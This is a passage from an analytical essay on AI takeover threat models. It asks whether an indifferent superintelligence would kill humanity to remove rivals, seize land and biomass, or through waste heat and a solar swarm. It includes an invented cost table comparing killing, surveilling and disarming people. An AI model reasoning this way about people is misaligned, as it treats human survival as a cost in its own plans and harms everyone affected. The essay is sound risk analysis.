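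The AI could be less confident about the long run. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as another commenter noted, which suggests that general intelligence does not require a data centre. It is doubtful that a defeated humanity could soon build another superintelligence, but quite plausible that it eventually could, since people might learn within a few centuries to do it with far less equipment than they need now.

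The danger from a new rival AI, by contrast, would be greatest just after the takeover, when the first AI had only one planet's resources and perhaps did not fully control them. A century later, the first AI might have spread through the solar system, while a rival would start with whatever people had put together. The conditions Soares's argument requires therefore overlap mainly in the confusion right after a takeover, if the AI has not yet secured all the chips and data centres. That period could be brief, but it is also when the AI would be deciding what to do about people.

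A defender of Soares can reply that a newcomer could be a problem for the first AI even if it didn't win. It might do serious damage, or the first AI might have to give it a share of its resources to avoid a conflict. An indifferent AI would have enough reason to kill everyone in advance if it expected those losses to outweigh the effort of killing them. This is a fair reply, and nobody has any evidence about how a conflict between two superintelligences of very unequal size would go. But the argument then depends on comparing a loss and an effort that might both be tiny.

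People might build a rival AI without meaning to challenge the one in power. They would already have lost control of one AI, and could lose control of the next. A sincere promise to live in peace would not remove this danger, since the people making it might be wrong about what they were building.

However, killing everyone would not remove every possible source of rivals. Other AIs might exist at the time of the takeover, some perhaps nearly as capable as the winner. The winner might also create a copy or a successor whose goals turned out to differ from its own. Because it would have far more equipment and skill for building AIs than the people it had defeated, its own projects might well be more likely than theirs to produce a dangerous rival.

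### Four ways of dealing with the danger

An AI that worried about a rival could ignore people, take away the equipment they would need, watch them, or kill them. To compare these responses, it could add what each one costs to the loss it would still expect:

total = c + p × L

Here c is the resources and time the response takes, p is the chance that people build a successful rival anyway, and L is what the AI would lose to that rival.

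Ignoring people takes no effort but leaves the risk, p, at its highest. Taking away their advanced chips, and the factories that make them, should be fairly easy for an AI that already controls both. People might eventually replace what they had lost, but a new chip industry would take years to build and would be easy to notice. Watching people takes more effort the more closely the AI does it, and the remaining risk depends on whether they can outwit it. Killing everyone leaves the least risk, but people would resist, and the fighting could damage things the AI wanted and delay its other plans.

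The following table uses invented numbers for an AI that is indifferent to people, has no use for them, and expects a future worth 1,000,000 units, all of which it would lose to a successful rival.

| Response | Cost of the response | Chance of a successful rival | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore people | 0 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Take away the means | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 120 |
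| Watch people | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 40 |
| Kill everyone | 60 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 61 |

Watching has the lowest total, so this AI lets people live under guard even though it cares nothing for them. If watching instead fails 1 time in 10,000 and nothing else changes, its expected loss rises from 10 to 100 and its total from 40 to 130. Killing then has the lowest total, at 61. The two responses tie when the chance that watching fails is 31 in a million.

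If killing required 10 units instead of 60, the AI would do better by killing in both cases. It might require that little once an AI had completely defeated humanity, so the table shows only that indifference alone doesn't determine whether an AI would kill.

The threat motive's contribution to G is the lowest total among the responses that leave people alive, minus the total for killing them. When watching people works badly, the response with the lowest total is to take away their means of resisting or building a rival AI. Its total is 120, so G is 59. An AI that valued human survival at 60 units would therefore spare people, even though 60 units is less than 0.01% of the value of the future it expects.

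Soares compares killing people with monitoring them closely and with hardening the AI's own infrastructure. He doesn't discuss taking away people's means of building a rival. This is probably the most serious omission in his argument, because people without those means are much easier to monitor. An AI watching for a new chip industry would have far less to track than one trying to follow everybody's thoughts and conversations. Suppose light checks add 5 units to the AI's loss from taking away the means and reduce the chance of a rival to 1 in 50,000. The total loss for the combination is then 45 units, compared with 61 for killing, so the indifferent AI spares people after all.

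### Whether an AI could rely on guards

Soares thinks people would fight back against being monitored. In a footnote, he says that killing everyone sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could find and stop every attempt to make a rival AI while people were trying to subvert it. He sees no reason for an AI to leave clever antagonists alive.

The commenter who had objected to telling people they would almost certainly die thought this worry was misplaced, because an AI could give every person several superintelligent guards. These could also help run the places where people lived and control the machinery there. The commenter estimated that the guards would use little energy compared with human bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

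A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 billion watts. Giving each person five guards that each ran on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses, would double that. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A trillionth of this, shared among eight billion people, is about 48,000 watts each. An AI that captured most of the Sun's light could therefore give everyone a large staff of guards using well under a trillionth of its energy.

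The commenter's estimate is sound for a mature AI civilization but not for an AI in the first months after a takeover. At first, the AI would have roughly the energy supply that people have now, about 20 trillion watts. If each guard needed 1,000 watts, about what a single top-end AI chip uses, five guards per person would need 40 trillion watts, twice the entire supply. The AI could still watch far fewer people, or watch buildings and power lines instead of individuals, and it would have to if it didn't want to use all its energy on guards.

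An argument about the resources needed for guards doesn't fully answer Soares, who mainly doubts whether they would work. The commenter's stronger point is that the guards would be more of the same impregnable machines that the AI would already be using everywhere else. An AI that ran a civilization of machines would have to protect it from faults, from copies of itself that went astray and from any other AIs. A system able to withstand those dangers could probably withstand a few billion people with no advanced chips. Without such a system, the AI would face other threats besides people, some of them perhaps worse.

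Guards would also have to work for a very long time, and even a tiny chance of failure adds up if it never shrinks. A system with a one in a million chance of failing in any decade would almost certainly fail at some point in the roughly five billion years the Sun has left. But if that chance halved every decade as the AI grew stronger, the total would stay below two in a million however long the AI kept watch, because all the later decades together would add less risk than the first. The length of time therefore supports Soares's argument only if people, or whatever they managed to build, could keep up with the AI's progress. It is hard to see how they would while the AI controlled their equipment and did its own research.

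Soares may well be right that an AI that has only just taken control, and has few resources to spare, would find it harder to watch people than to kill them. That argument weakens as the AI becomes more powerful. Watching people then takes fewer resources and is more reliable, so a preference for killing them depends on smaller and smaller differences between the two options.

### Whether everyone would have to die

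Soares writes about humanity as a whole, but only a small part of it could resist an AI or build a rival. A newborn baby, for example, can do neither. An AI that wanted only to be safe might seem to have reason to kill certain soldiers, officials and engineers, but no one else.

Killing only the experts would protect the AI only temporarily, because the survivors could train new engineers, and a baby might grow up to be one. The AI would still have to watch the survivors or control their equipment. If it could do that well enough, it would have little reason to kill the experts in the first place.

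A weak AI in the middle of a conflict might not kill selectively. It might be unable to tell who was dangerous, and if it was indifferent to people, it would have no reason to try to find out. Greenblatt allows that an AI without total dominance might improve its chances of keeping power by exterminating most people, many of whom would never have threatened it.

Even so, an indifferent AI might not bother to hunt down the last people on remote islands. On the invented scale above, a community of ten thousand islanders with a one-in-a-billion chance of ever producing a rival would be an expected loss of a thousandth of a unit. If finding them meant losing one unit, the AI would leave them alone.

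The islanders' descendants might one day be numerous enough to worry about, but the AI could come back and contain them then. It would have had generations to grow stronger, so it could do this with less effort than when it first left the islanders alone.

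## Using human bodies, land and living things as material

An AI with nothing to fear from people might still want the matter in their bodies or the land they live on. Yudkowsky's line about atoms describes people as a resource, and simple arithmetic gives the size of that resource.

### What human bodies contain

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) puts the average human at 50 kg, counting children. At that average, eight billion people would weigh 400 million tonnes and fill a cube about 740 metres on each side. About 60 million tonnes of this is carbon, and people already dig up that much carbon as coal in less than a week. Most of the rest is oxygen and hydrogen, which an AI could get from seawater. Phosphorus is scarcer and makes up about 1% of a body, but humanity contains only around 4 million tonnes of it, roughly two months' output from the world's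 phosphate mines.

The energy in a human body is known because an archaeologist wanted to find out whether prehistoric cannibals ate each other for food. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, added up the fat and protein in a 66 kg man and got about 144,000 kilocalories. Scaled down to 50 kg, that is about 456 million joules, or as much as 14 litres of petrol. For eight billion people, the total is

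8 × 10^9 × 4.56 × 10^8 J ≈ 3.6 × 10^18 J

Sunlight delivers this much energy to the Earth in about 21 seconds, at about 1.7 × 10^17 joules per second. People now use the same amount in two days. Cole's figure rests on analyses of only four bodies, all male, but even if the true value were twice as high, sunlight would still deliver that much energy in under a minute.

Cole found that a human body provides far less food than the large animals prehistoric people regularly ate, such as mammoths and red deer. People were also presumably harder to hunt than small game, he added, because they could fight back, run away and outwit their hunters. He therefore doubted that hunger alone explained the cannibalism. An AI would face the same difficulty, since a human body contains only as much energy as 14 litres of petrol, and chasing a person could easily use more than that. Livestock would be easier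 to collect because they already live in fields and sheds, and they contain nearly twice as much carbon as people, according to Bar-On and colleagues. Nobody collects termites for fuel, although they contain about as much carbon as people do.

Bodies can be worth hunting over long distances if they contain something hard to get elsewhere. Whaling crews crossed oceans for oil because a large whale held many tonnes of it and there were few good substitutes. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that whaling and other hunting cut the total mass of marine mammals about fivefold. The human body contains no raw material as valuable as whale oil was, at least to an AI that already controls the world's mines and oil wells.

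### The energy in all living things

The whole biosphere holds far more energy than human bodies do. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion and people 0.06 billion. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) uses a conversion of 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon, which gives a total of 1.9 × 10^22 joules. That is over 5,000 times the energy in human bodies, but sunlight still delivers as much in about 31 hours. Bar-On and colleagues think their total could be off by a factor of 1.7 either way, so the time could be anywhere from 18 to 52 hours.

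An AI couldn't easily collect all the carbon in living things. About 15% of it is in microbes deep underground or beneath the seafloor, many of which take centuries to replace themselves. Most of the rest is in wood.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalled that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day, but warned that he hadn't done the calculation for years. To check it, we need the amount of sunlight that reaches the ground, which is little more than half of what arrives at the top of the atmosphere. Averaged over day and night and all latitudes, the ground receives about 185 watts per square metre, or 16 million joules (MJ) a day.

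The result depends heavily on which square metre he meant. *The Woody Planet* reports that forests hold close to 80% of all biomass. The following table applies that share to Bar-On and colleagues' estimate of 470 billion tonnes of carbon in land biomass, with an assumed forest area of 41 million square kilometres.

| Area | Energy in living things, per square metre | Time for sunlight at the ground to match it |
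|---|---|---|
| Forest | 320 MJ | 20 days |
| Other land, including ice and desert | 30 MJ | 2 days |
| All land | 110 MJ | 7 days |
| Ocean | 0.6 MJ | under an hour |
| Whole planet, including deep microbes | 38 MJ | 2.4 days |

Soares's figure is therefore about right for land, too low for forests and about four times too high for the planet as a whole. For land, it is even closer when the comparison is made in electricity. A solar panel turns about 20% of sunlight into electricity, and a power station burning the plants might convert 35% of their energy. At those rates, burning everything on an average square metre of land would yield as much electricity as a panel of the same size produces in 12 days.

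### "Why not mine asteroids instead?"

Soares argues that an indifferent AI wouldn't have to choose between using living things and using resources in space, since it can use every source that yields more energy than it takes to collect. He is answering the many people who think these numbers show that an AI would leave the Earth alone. They reason that if living things yield only as much energy as a day or two of sunlight, an AI could get far more by going into space and mining asteroids. Extra energy early on would also speed up the AI's thinking and the building of its space probes. Faster probes could reach some galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

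*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* makes a similar point with money. It argues that asking an AI to give up the sunlight that falls on the Earth is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. He would refuse, even though he would barely miss it. The comparison works better for sunlight than for forests, because Arnault can keep the $77 by doing nothing, whereas an AI would have to send out machines to cut down the trees.

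Christiano replied to Soares that the biosphere's energy might help an AI develop slightly faster, but that this gain was "a rounding error" compared with the time it would lose by keeping the Earth habitable. Whether the gain is that small depends on when the AI collects the energy. Just after a takeover, when the AI has roughly the energy supply that people have now, the biosphere's energy would equal 30 years of that supply. For an AI that captured all the sunlight reaching the Earth, it would equal 31 hours of supply, and for one that captured the Sun's entire output, about 50 millionths of a second.

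So living things would be most valuable to an AI when it had the fewest machines to collect them. At that stage it would also have better options. Schramski and colleagues estimate that recoverable fossil fuels hold up to about twice as much energy as living things, and the mines, wells and pipelines to supply them already exist. Solar panels would soon overtake both. If panels covered 1% of the world's land, they would take less than four years to generate as much electricity as power stations could get from burning the entire biosphere, and they would keep generating it afterwards.

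None of this refutes Soares, because an AI could burn coal, build panels and cut down forests at the same time. But it would have to decide what each machine should do first. One commenter under his post argued that an AI would have limited machines and attention, so burning the biosphere in Antarctica, for example, might take too much "legwork" to be worthwhile. Another replied that if a shortage of machines were holding the AI back, it would prioritize building more.

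An example shows what each commenter gets right. Suppose a machine can spend a year either building a copy of itself or harvesting wood worth half a machine. The AI does better by building the copy, so it leaves the forest standing for now. The following year it has twice as many machines and faces the same choice, so it leaves the forest standing again. It harvests the forest only when it runs short of space or materials for more machines, because wood worth half a machine is then better than nothing.

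An AI with more valuable things to do would therefore only delay the harvest. If it could keep expanding into space, the delay might be very long, which would matter a great deal to the people living on Earth. It would leave something alone permanently only if collecting it took more resources than it yielded. Scattered shrubs on a mountainside, for example, might never be worth collecting, unless better machines made the job easier.

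Soares's argument is most convincing where the AI has to clear the land anyway. Another commenter pointed out that burning plants gives only a one-off supply of energy, built up over years of growth. The reply was that an AI might as well take that supply and then put solar panels on the same spot. This is right, because once the trees are cut down to make room, using the wood takes little extra effort.

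The same reasoning is a weak reason to kill people, who are scattered, resist, and each contain very little usable material. An AI that had already killed people for some other reason might use their remains, but the material would not have been why it killed them. An AI that wanted only the energy in plants could also spare all crops and lose little fuel, since Bar-On and colleagues estimate that crops make up about 2% of the world's plant mass.

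### Taking the land

Land is different because it keeps its value after a single harvest. According to Our World in Data's *Half of the world’s habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024), farms take up 44% of habitable land, meaning land that isn't glacier, desert or otherwise barren. That is 48 million square kilometres, or about 6,000 square metres for each person alive. A third of it is cropland and two-thirds is grazing land.

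If an AI covered those 6,000 square metres with solar panels, they would generate about 220,000 watts on average and produce as much energy as the person's body contains in 34 minutes. The land that feeds people is therefore far more valuable to an AI than their bodies, and is the significant part of the resource motive. The land is also more valuable than the plants growing on it, since panels on average land would take less than two weeks to generate more energy than burning those plants would release.

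An AI could kill people by building over farmland, even if it didn't use their bodies or intend their deaths. Harvests would shrink as solar panels, factories and data centres replaced fields. The world's grain stocks would last a few months, and then people without another source of food would starve. Some would move to land the AI hadn't reached, but the more people crowded onto it, the less each would have to eat. If the AI kept taking land, they would eventually have nowhere to go.

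An AI could take a lot of land before that happened, however. Our World in Data reports that livestock use 80% of farmland, yet meat, dairy and farmed fish provide only 17% of the world's calories. Crops that people eat directly use 16% of farmland. If people lived entirely on such crops and yields stayed the same, they would need about a fifth of today's farmland, or 6% of Earth's land. An AI could take the rest and still leave enough to feed everyone.

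But people would survive only if the AI left them the right 6%, along with the water, fertiliser and transport that farming depends on. An AI that cared slightly about people might build around them, but an indifferent one would build wherever was most convenient. Flat land near water, roads and power lines would suit its factories as well as it suits farms.

An AI might also start with land nobody uses. Our World in Data classes 14% of the world's land, about 20 million square kilometres, as desert or otherwise barren. Covered with solar panels, it would generate more than 35 times the energy people use today. This is a good reason to think that an AI with modest needs would not need farmland. But if its energy use started at today's human level and kept doubling, the barren land would have room for only five doublings. The sixth would need another 17 million square kilometres, and only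 about 3 million would be left. An AI whose industry doubled every year would run out of barren land in the sixth year, unless it had moved enough of its industry out to sea or into space by then.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about indifferent agents shows only that such an AI would take something from the region where people live. Judging by the energy figures, it would probably want land long before it wanted bodies, and the danger to people would probably depend on how much land it took and how quickly.

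Humans have already done something similar to other animals. A thousand years ago, farms covered less than 4% of the land free of ice and desert. Their spread since then has made food production the biggest driver of biodiversity loss, according to Our World in Data. Schramski and colleagues estimate that people have reduced the total mass of living things by about 45% in the last 2,000 years, mainly by clearing and degrading land. Farmers who cleared forests usually had no use for most of the animals there and no wish to harm them. Many species died out, and others survive in the forest that remains.

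## Waste heat, altered air and lost sunlight

An AI could kill people who depend on farms even if it left every farm alone. Industry gives off heat and changes the air, and industry in space can block sunlight, so it can harm people thousands of kilometres from the nearest factory. These deaths would be side effects, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to slow down to prevent them. How soon people died would depend mainly on how fast the AI's industry grew.

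### How fast robot-run industry could grow

Industry grows slowly because factories need workers, who can't be manufactured. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued in 2025 that AI and robots could remove this limit and start an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill divide this explosion into three phases. First, AIs direct human workers, then machines build more machines without human help, and eventually factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for industry doubling every week.

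*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a more cautious estimate based on existing technology. Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and what machinery and buildings each one holds. He estimated that if robots and computers did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output would double about once a year. Today's economy takes decades to double because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

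The robots would hardly affect the growth rate. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30 of human labour every hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Machinery, buildings and power stations take much longer to reproduce, so they largely determine how fast growth can be. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder's central growth rate is 0.788 a year, or a doubling every ten and a half months. When he adds construction delays in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, the rate falls to about 0.68, or a doubling every year.

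The doubling time rises to 20 months if the economy reinvests only half its output, and to nearly two years if it runs on solar and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels. Growth would also start slowly because the world has few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two years to double again.

Better technology could make growth much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* calculates how long a solar power system would take to produce the energy needed to build another one. Today's panels take about a year. Binder's design, which uses thin plastic sheets that last only a year, takes about ten days, even counting batteries and 1,000 km power lines. Once he includes factories and delays, energy alone would allow a doubling every ten days to a month. This is an upper limit on speed, since chips and robots might take longer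 to reproduce than solar panels.

A commenter under the first part thought chip factories could well hold growth back. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years, and that a shortage of one precision component would currently cap humanoid robot production at about 500,000 a year. A reader who recommended Binder's essay and an interview with him (Moorhouse, 2026) thought his analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but barely addressed how likely it was.

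That is a fair criticism of a forecast for the human economy, but it matters less for an AI that has already taken over and wants to grow. Another commenter asked who would buy the output of an economy that kept doubling. The reply compared the AI to a player building automated factories on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on whether the native creatures want the products.

However, the AI might not want fast growth. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt suggests that it might not care about industry or might dislike change. But if several AIs shared power and only some wanted to expand, expansion would still happen unless the others made a deal with them or fought them. Similarly, Binder argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that competition makes restraint unstable.

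### The planet's heat balance

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it to space. Nachtrieb and Smith call this the Kelvin Limit and include it among five limits to the growth of AI data centres (discussed in DSHR's Blog, 2026).

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out the consequences from the planet's energy balance. When the temperature is steady, the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

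F + Q = τσT⁴

F is the sunlight the planet absorbs and Q is the waste heat, both in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant that relates temperature to radiation, and τ accounts for the greenhouse effect, which returns some of the surface's heat.

Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches this light, so the average is 340 watts. The planet reflects about 30% of that and absorbs the other 238. Without waste heat, the average surface temperature is 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. Dividing the equation with waste heat by the one without it removes τ and σ:

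T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

For small amounts of heat, this is close to a straight line, with 0.3 °C of warming for each watt per square metre.

People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. But if energy use doubled six times, to 64 times today's level, waste heat would rise to 2.5 watts per square metre, and after ten doublings, at 1,024 times today's level, it would reach 40.

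The formula leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and water that absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. That is 0.77 °C for each watt per square metre, two and a half times the figure without feedbacks.

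| Doublings from today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.8 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 8 | 10 | 3 °C | 8 °C |
| 10 | 40 | 11 °C | 31 °C, but unreliable |
| 12 | 160 | 40 °C | no useful estimate |

The straight-line estimate slightly exaggerates the warming without feedbacks, giving 12 °C instead of 11 °C after ten doublings, because a hotter surface radiates disproportionately more heat. The more serious error concerns feedbacks, which scientists have estimated for warming of a few degrees and which may grow stronger in a much hotter climate. An atmosphere saturated with water vapour can radiate only about 280 to 300 watts per square metre to space, however hot the surface gets. Ten doublings would raise the total incoming heat to 278 watts per square metre. Somewhere beyond that, the planet could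 no longer radiate away all the heat it received, and the temperature would keep rising as the oceans evaporated. The real threshold is probably somewhat higher, because regions of dry air let more heat escape.

Balbi and Lingam tested their formula against a detailed climate simulation of heat from industry in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula seems to underestimate the warming, as they expected.

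### How much heat people could survive

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it through the skin. Sweat cannot cool the skin below the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. If the wet-bulb temperature reaches about 35 °C, heat builds up in the body, and even a healthy person sitting in the shade will die within hours.

Balbi and Lingam cite Sherwood and Huber's estimate that 12 °C of warming could for this reason make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people and other placental mammals. They also cite Strona and Bradshaw's models, in which a rapid rise of only 6 °C causes biodiversity to collapse worldwide because species depend on one another. By the formula without feedbacks, waste heat would cause 6 °C of warming after about nine doublings and 12 °C after ten. With feedbacks, each level of warming would come about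 one and a half doublings sooner.

The oceans would delay this a little, because they take time to warm. A rough model assumes that only the top 70 metres of the ocean warm and that energy use doubles every year. In this model, the planet has warmed by 5 to 7 °C when waste heat reaches 40 watts per square metre, and warming passes 12 °C within another year or so.

Twelve degrees of warming would not kill everyone directly. People could live near the poles, on high ground or in cooled buildings, if they still had food and power. Greenblatt points out that an AI with an extremely small motivation to keep people alive might wreck the planet but keep them in a shelter. An indifferent AI would build no shelters, and its industry would still be growing when people reached the poles.

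The physicist Tom Murphy (2022) made a similar calculation for human energy use. He assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. According to UC San Diego's *Outer Limits*, he found that the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy stresses that this holds for any energy source, even one nobody has thought of yet, in a remark quoted in *Energy and Human Ambitions on a Finite Planet* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion. He had made a similar argument in *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) on his blog, Do the Math, using the 2.9% a year at which American energy use had typically grown since 1650.

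The formula above agrees with Murphy's result. To bring the surface to 100 °C, energy use would have to grow about 11,000-fold, or double 13.4 times. That would take about 410 years at 2.3% growth a year, but less than 14 years if energy use doubled every year.

Murphy used this to show that growth in energy use has to stop, not as a prediction. People would have every reason to stop it before the heat killed them, but a misaligned AI might not. Many chips can run at 80 °C, and a surface at 100 °C radiates 2.8 times as much heat as one at 15 °C, so an AI that needed to get rid of waste heat could run more industry on a hotter planet. It would have to protect any equipment that the heat would damage, but it could keep expanding its industry past the temperature that people can survive.

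### Where the energy comes from

The amount of heat depends on the power source. Sunlight that falls on dark ground turns into heat anyway. A solar panel turns some of that light into electricity, which becomes heat when a machine uses it. Solar panels therefore add heat to the planet only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and efficient panels would add about 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power.

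Real panels do worse, because they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light. On grassland that reflected 20%, it would add about half a watt of heat for each watt of electricity. On bright desert that reflected 35%, it would add 1.25 watts. A panel floating on the sea would slightly cool the planet, because the sea reflects less light than the panel.

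Nuclear power, including fusion, releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. A typical nuclear power station releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Power beamed down from space is also all new heat, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed the Earth. The same is true of heat from fossil fuels, but an industry about 1,000 times the size of today's would use up all recoverable fossil fuels in about three weeks.

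This makes the heat limit less important for an AI that relies on solar panels on land. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, 300 times what people use today, so the AI would run out of land after energy use had doubled little more than eight times. People would have lost their farms before the heat became unbearable. Waste heat would be the greater danger if the AI left the land alone and kept growing on fusion or power from space.

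The AI could also offset its waste heat by blocking some sunlight. Balbi and Lingam mention sunshades in space and reflective particles in the air. To cancel 40 watts per square metre, the AI would have to block about 17% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. Many crops could probably survive that, but an indifferent AI would do it only if its machines needed the cooler climate.

### Boiling the oceans

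People who expect an AI takeover to kill everyone often say that the AI would "boil the oceans". *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the oceans as a coolant that an AI could boil off to run more computers. Greenblatt also lists boiling oceans among the ways industrial growth could kill people.

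The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10^21 kg of water at an average of about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram of seawater to 100 °C takes about 384,000 joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million. The total is

1.4 × 10^21 × 2.64 × 10^6 J ≈ 3.7 × 10^27 J

At today's rate of energy use, this would take about six million years, even if none of the heat escaped. With all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, it would take about a thousand years, and with the Sun's entire output, ten seconds.

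An industry that started at 20 terawatts and doubled its power use every year would take about 22 years to use enough energy to boil the oceans. By then it would be using nearly 500 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Coal and solar panels on the ground could not supply that much, so almost all of it would have to come from fusion or from space.

Boiling water would also be an odd way to cool a planet. It cools a machine because the steam carries heat away, but the heat stays on Earth, and the steam releases it when it condenses. The oceans would only provide one-time storage for heat that the planet couldn't radiate fast enough. An AI might want that storage if it sufficiently valued a few more years of fast growth, which would allow several more doublings.

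People would die long before the oceans boiled. Warming the top 70 metres of the ocean by 12 °C takes about 1.2 × 10^24 joules, a three-thousandth of the energy needed to boil the whole ocean away. The phrase "boil the oceans" therefore overstates how much industry it would take to kill people.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas applied the heat limit to microscopic machines that would copy themselves by consuming living things. Nobody has built such machines. He concluded that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would take about 20 months to consume the whole biosphere. Faster machines would run hotter and be easier to detect, but detection would not help people who could no longer respond because they had already lost control of the world to an AI.

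### Altered air

Air pollution already kills about seven million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. An AI would have reason to remove pollutants that harmed its equipment, such as dust that settled on its solar panels or acid that corroded its machines. It would have no such reason to remove fine soot that harmed only lungs. Pollution from a much larger industry could kill a great many people, but probably not all of them, because it is worst near its source and people can filter indoor air.

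Greenhouse gases spread around the planet. Binder says that burning coal on the scale of an industrial explosion would be catastrophic for the climate, and he expects this to limit fossil fuel use long before supplies run out. People would have reason to respect that limit because they need a livable climate, but it might not restrain an AI, which could grow faster on fossil fuels than on solar or nuclear power.

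People now burn about 10 billion tonnes of fossil carbon a year. Binder gives world reserves as about 1,000 billion tonnes, and resources that are harder to extract as at least 7,500 billion. If the amount burned doubled every year, the reserves would last just over six years and the larger amount nine. If half of that carbon stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would rise from about 430 parts per million to about 2,200, and the planet would eventually be about 9 °C warmer than in preindustrial times. The danger to people would be this warming, added to the waste heat. The gas itself would not poison them, since people already breathe that concentration in stuffy classrooms.

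An AI might also take carbon out of the air to use as a material, but this would become a danger only if it wanted vastly more than it would need for solar panels. The atmosphere holds about 900 billion tonnes of carbon. Removing two-thirds of that would leave too little for wheat and rice to grow well, and would cool the planet by several degrees. Covering all the world's land with Binder's plastic solar panels would take only about 22 billion tonnes. Coal is also a much more concentrated source of carbon than air, in which fewer than one molecule in 2,000 is carbon dioxide.

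Oxygen is even harder to use up. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning all 7,500 billion tonnes of carbon would consume less than 2%. An AI might want to remove oxygen because it rusts iron and feeds fires. But if it removed half, the air at sea level would still have as much oxygen as the air at 5,500 metres, not far above the highest town where people live permanently. Locking up that half as rust would take over 5,000 times the iron resources Binder lists. Sealing the factories and filling them with nitrogen would protect the machines with far less effort, without changing the air outside.

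### A swarm around the Sun

An AI could avoid overheating the Earth by moving its industry into space, where it could spread its waste heat over a much larger area. Balbi and Lingam describe this as a way for any technological civilization to keep growing without making its home planet uninhabitable. But if the AI's industry kept growing there, it could eventually cut off the Earth's sunlight.

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star to capture most of its light. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but collectors between the Earth and the Sun would block that light unless the AI arranged them to let it through.

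Even a thin swarm could change the climate. If it blocked 1% of the Earth's sunlight and sent its own heat elsewhere, the planet would cool by about 0.7 °C without feedbacks and nearly 2 °C with them. At 4%, the Earth would eventually become colder than in the last ice age, when it was about 6 °C below preindustrial temperatures. If the swarm blocked all the light, plants would stop growing at once, and most of the land would freeze within weeks.

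However, some of a swarm's heat might still reach the Earth. The collectors would absorb sunlight, use the energy and then radiate it as infrared, which is invisible. If the swarm radiated equally in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared instead of sunlight. The planet would settle at an average of about 5 °C, in permanent darkness. Soares warns that the Earth would freeze if an AI took the Sun's energy, which isn't quite right for this kind of swarm. People would still starve, because crops can't grow on infrared.

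If the AI cared slightly about people, it might leave a gap in the swarm to let sunlight through. The Earth would then absorb its usual 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, plus up to 340 watts of infrared from the rest of the swarm. To lose that much heat, it would have to radiate like an object at 45 °C. Today it radiates like one at about −18 °C, and the greenhouse effect keeps the surface much warmer than that. If the AI did nothing more than leave a gap, the heat would therefore kill people. If Anyone Builds It notes this danger and says the AI would have to aim the infrared carefully. It could do so by pointing the hot sides of its collectors away from the Earth.

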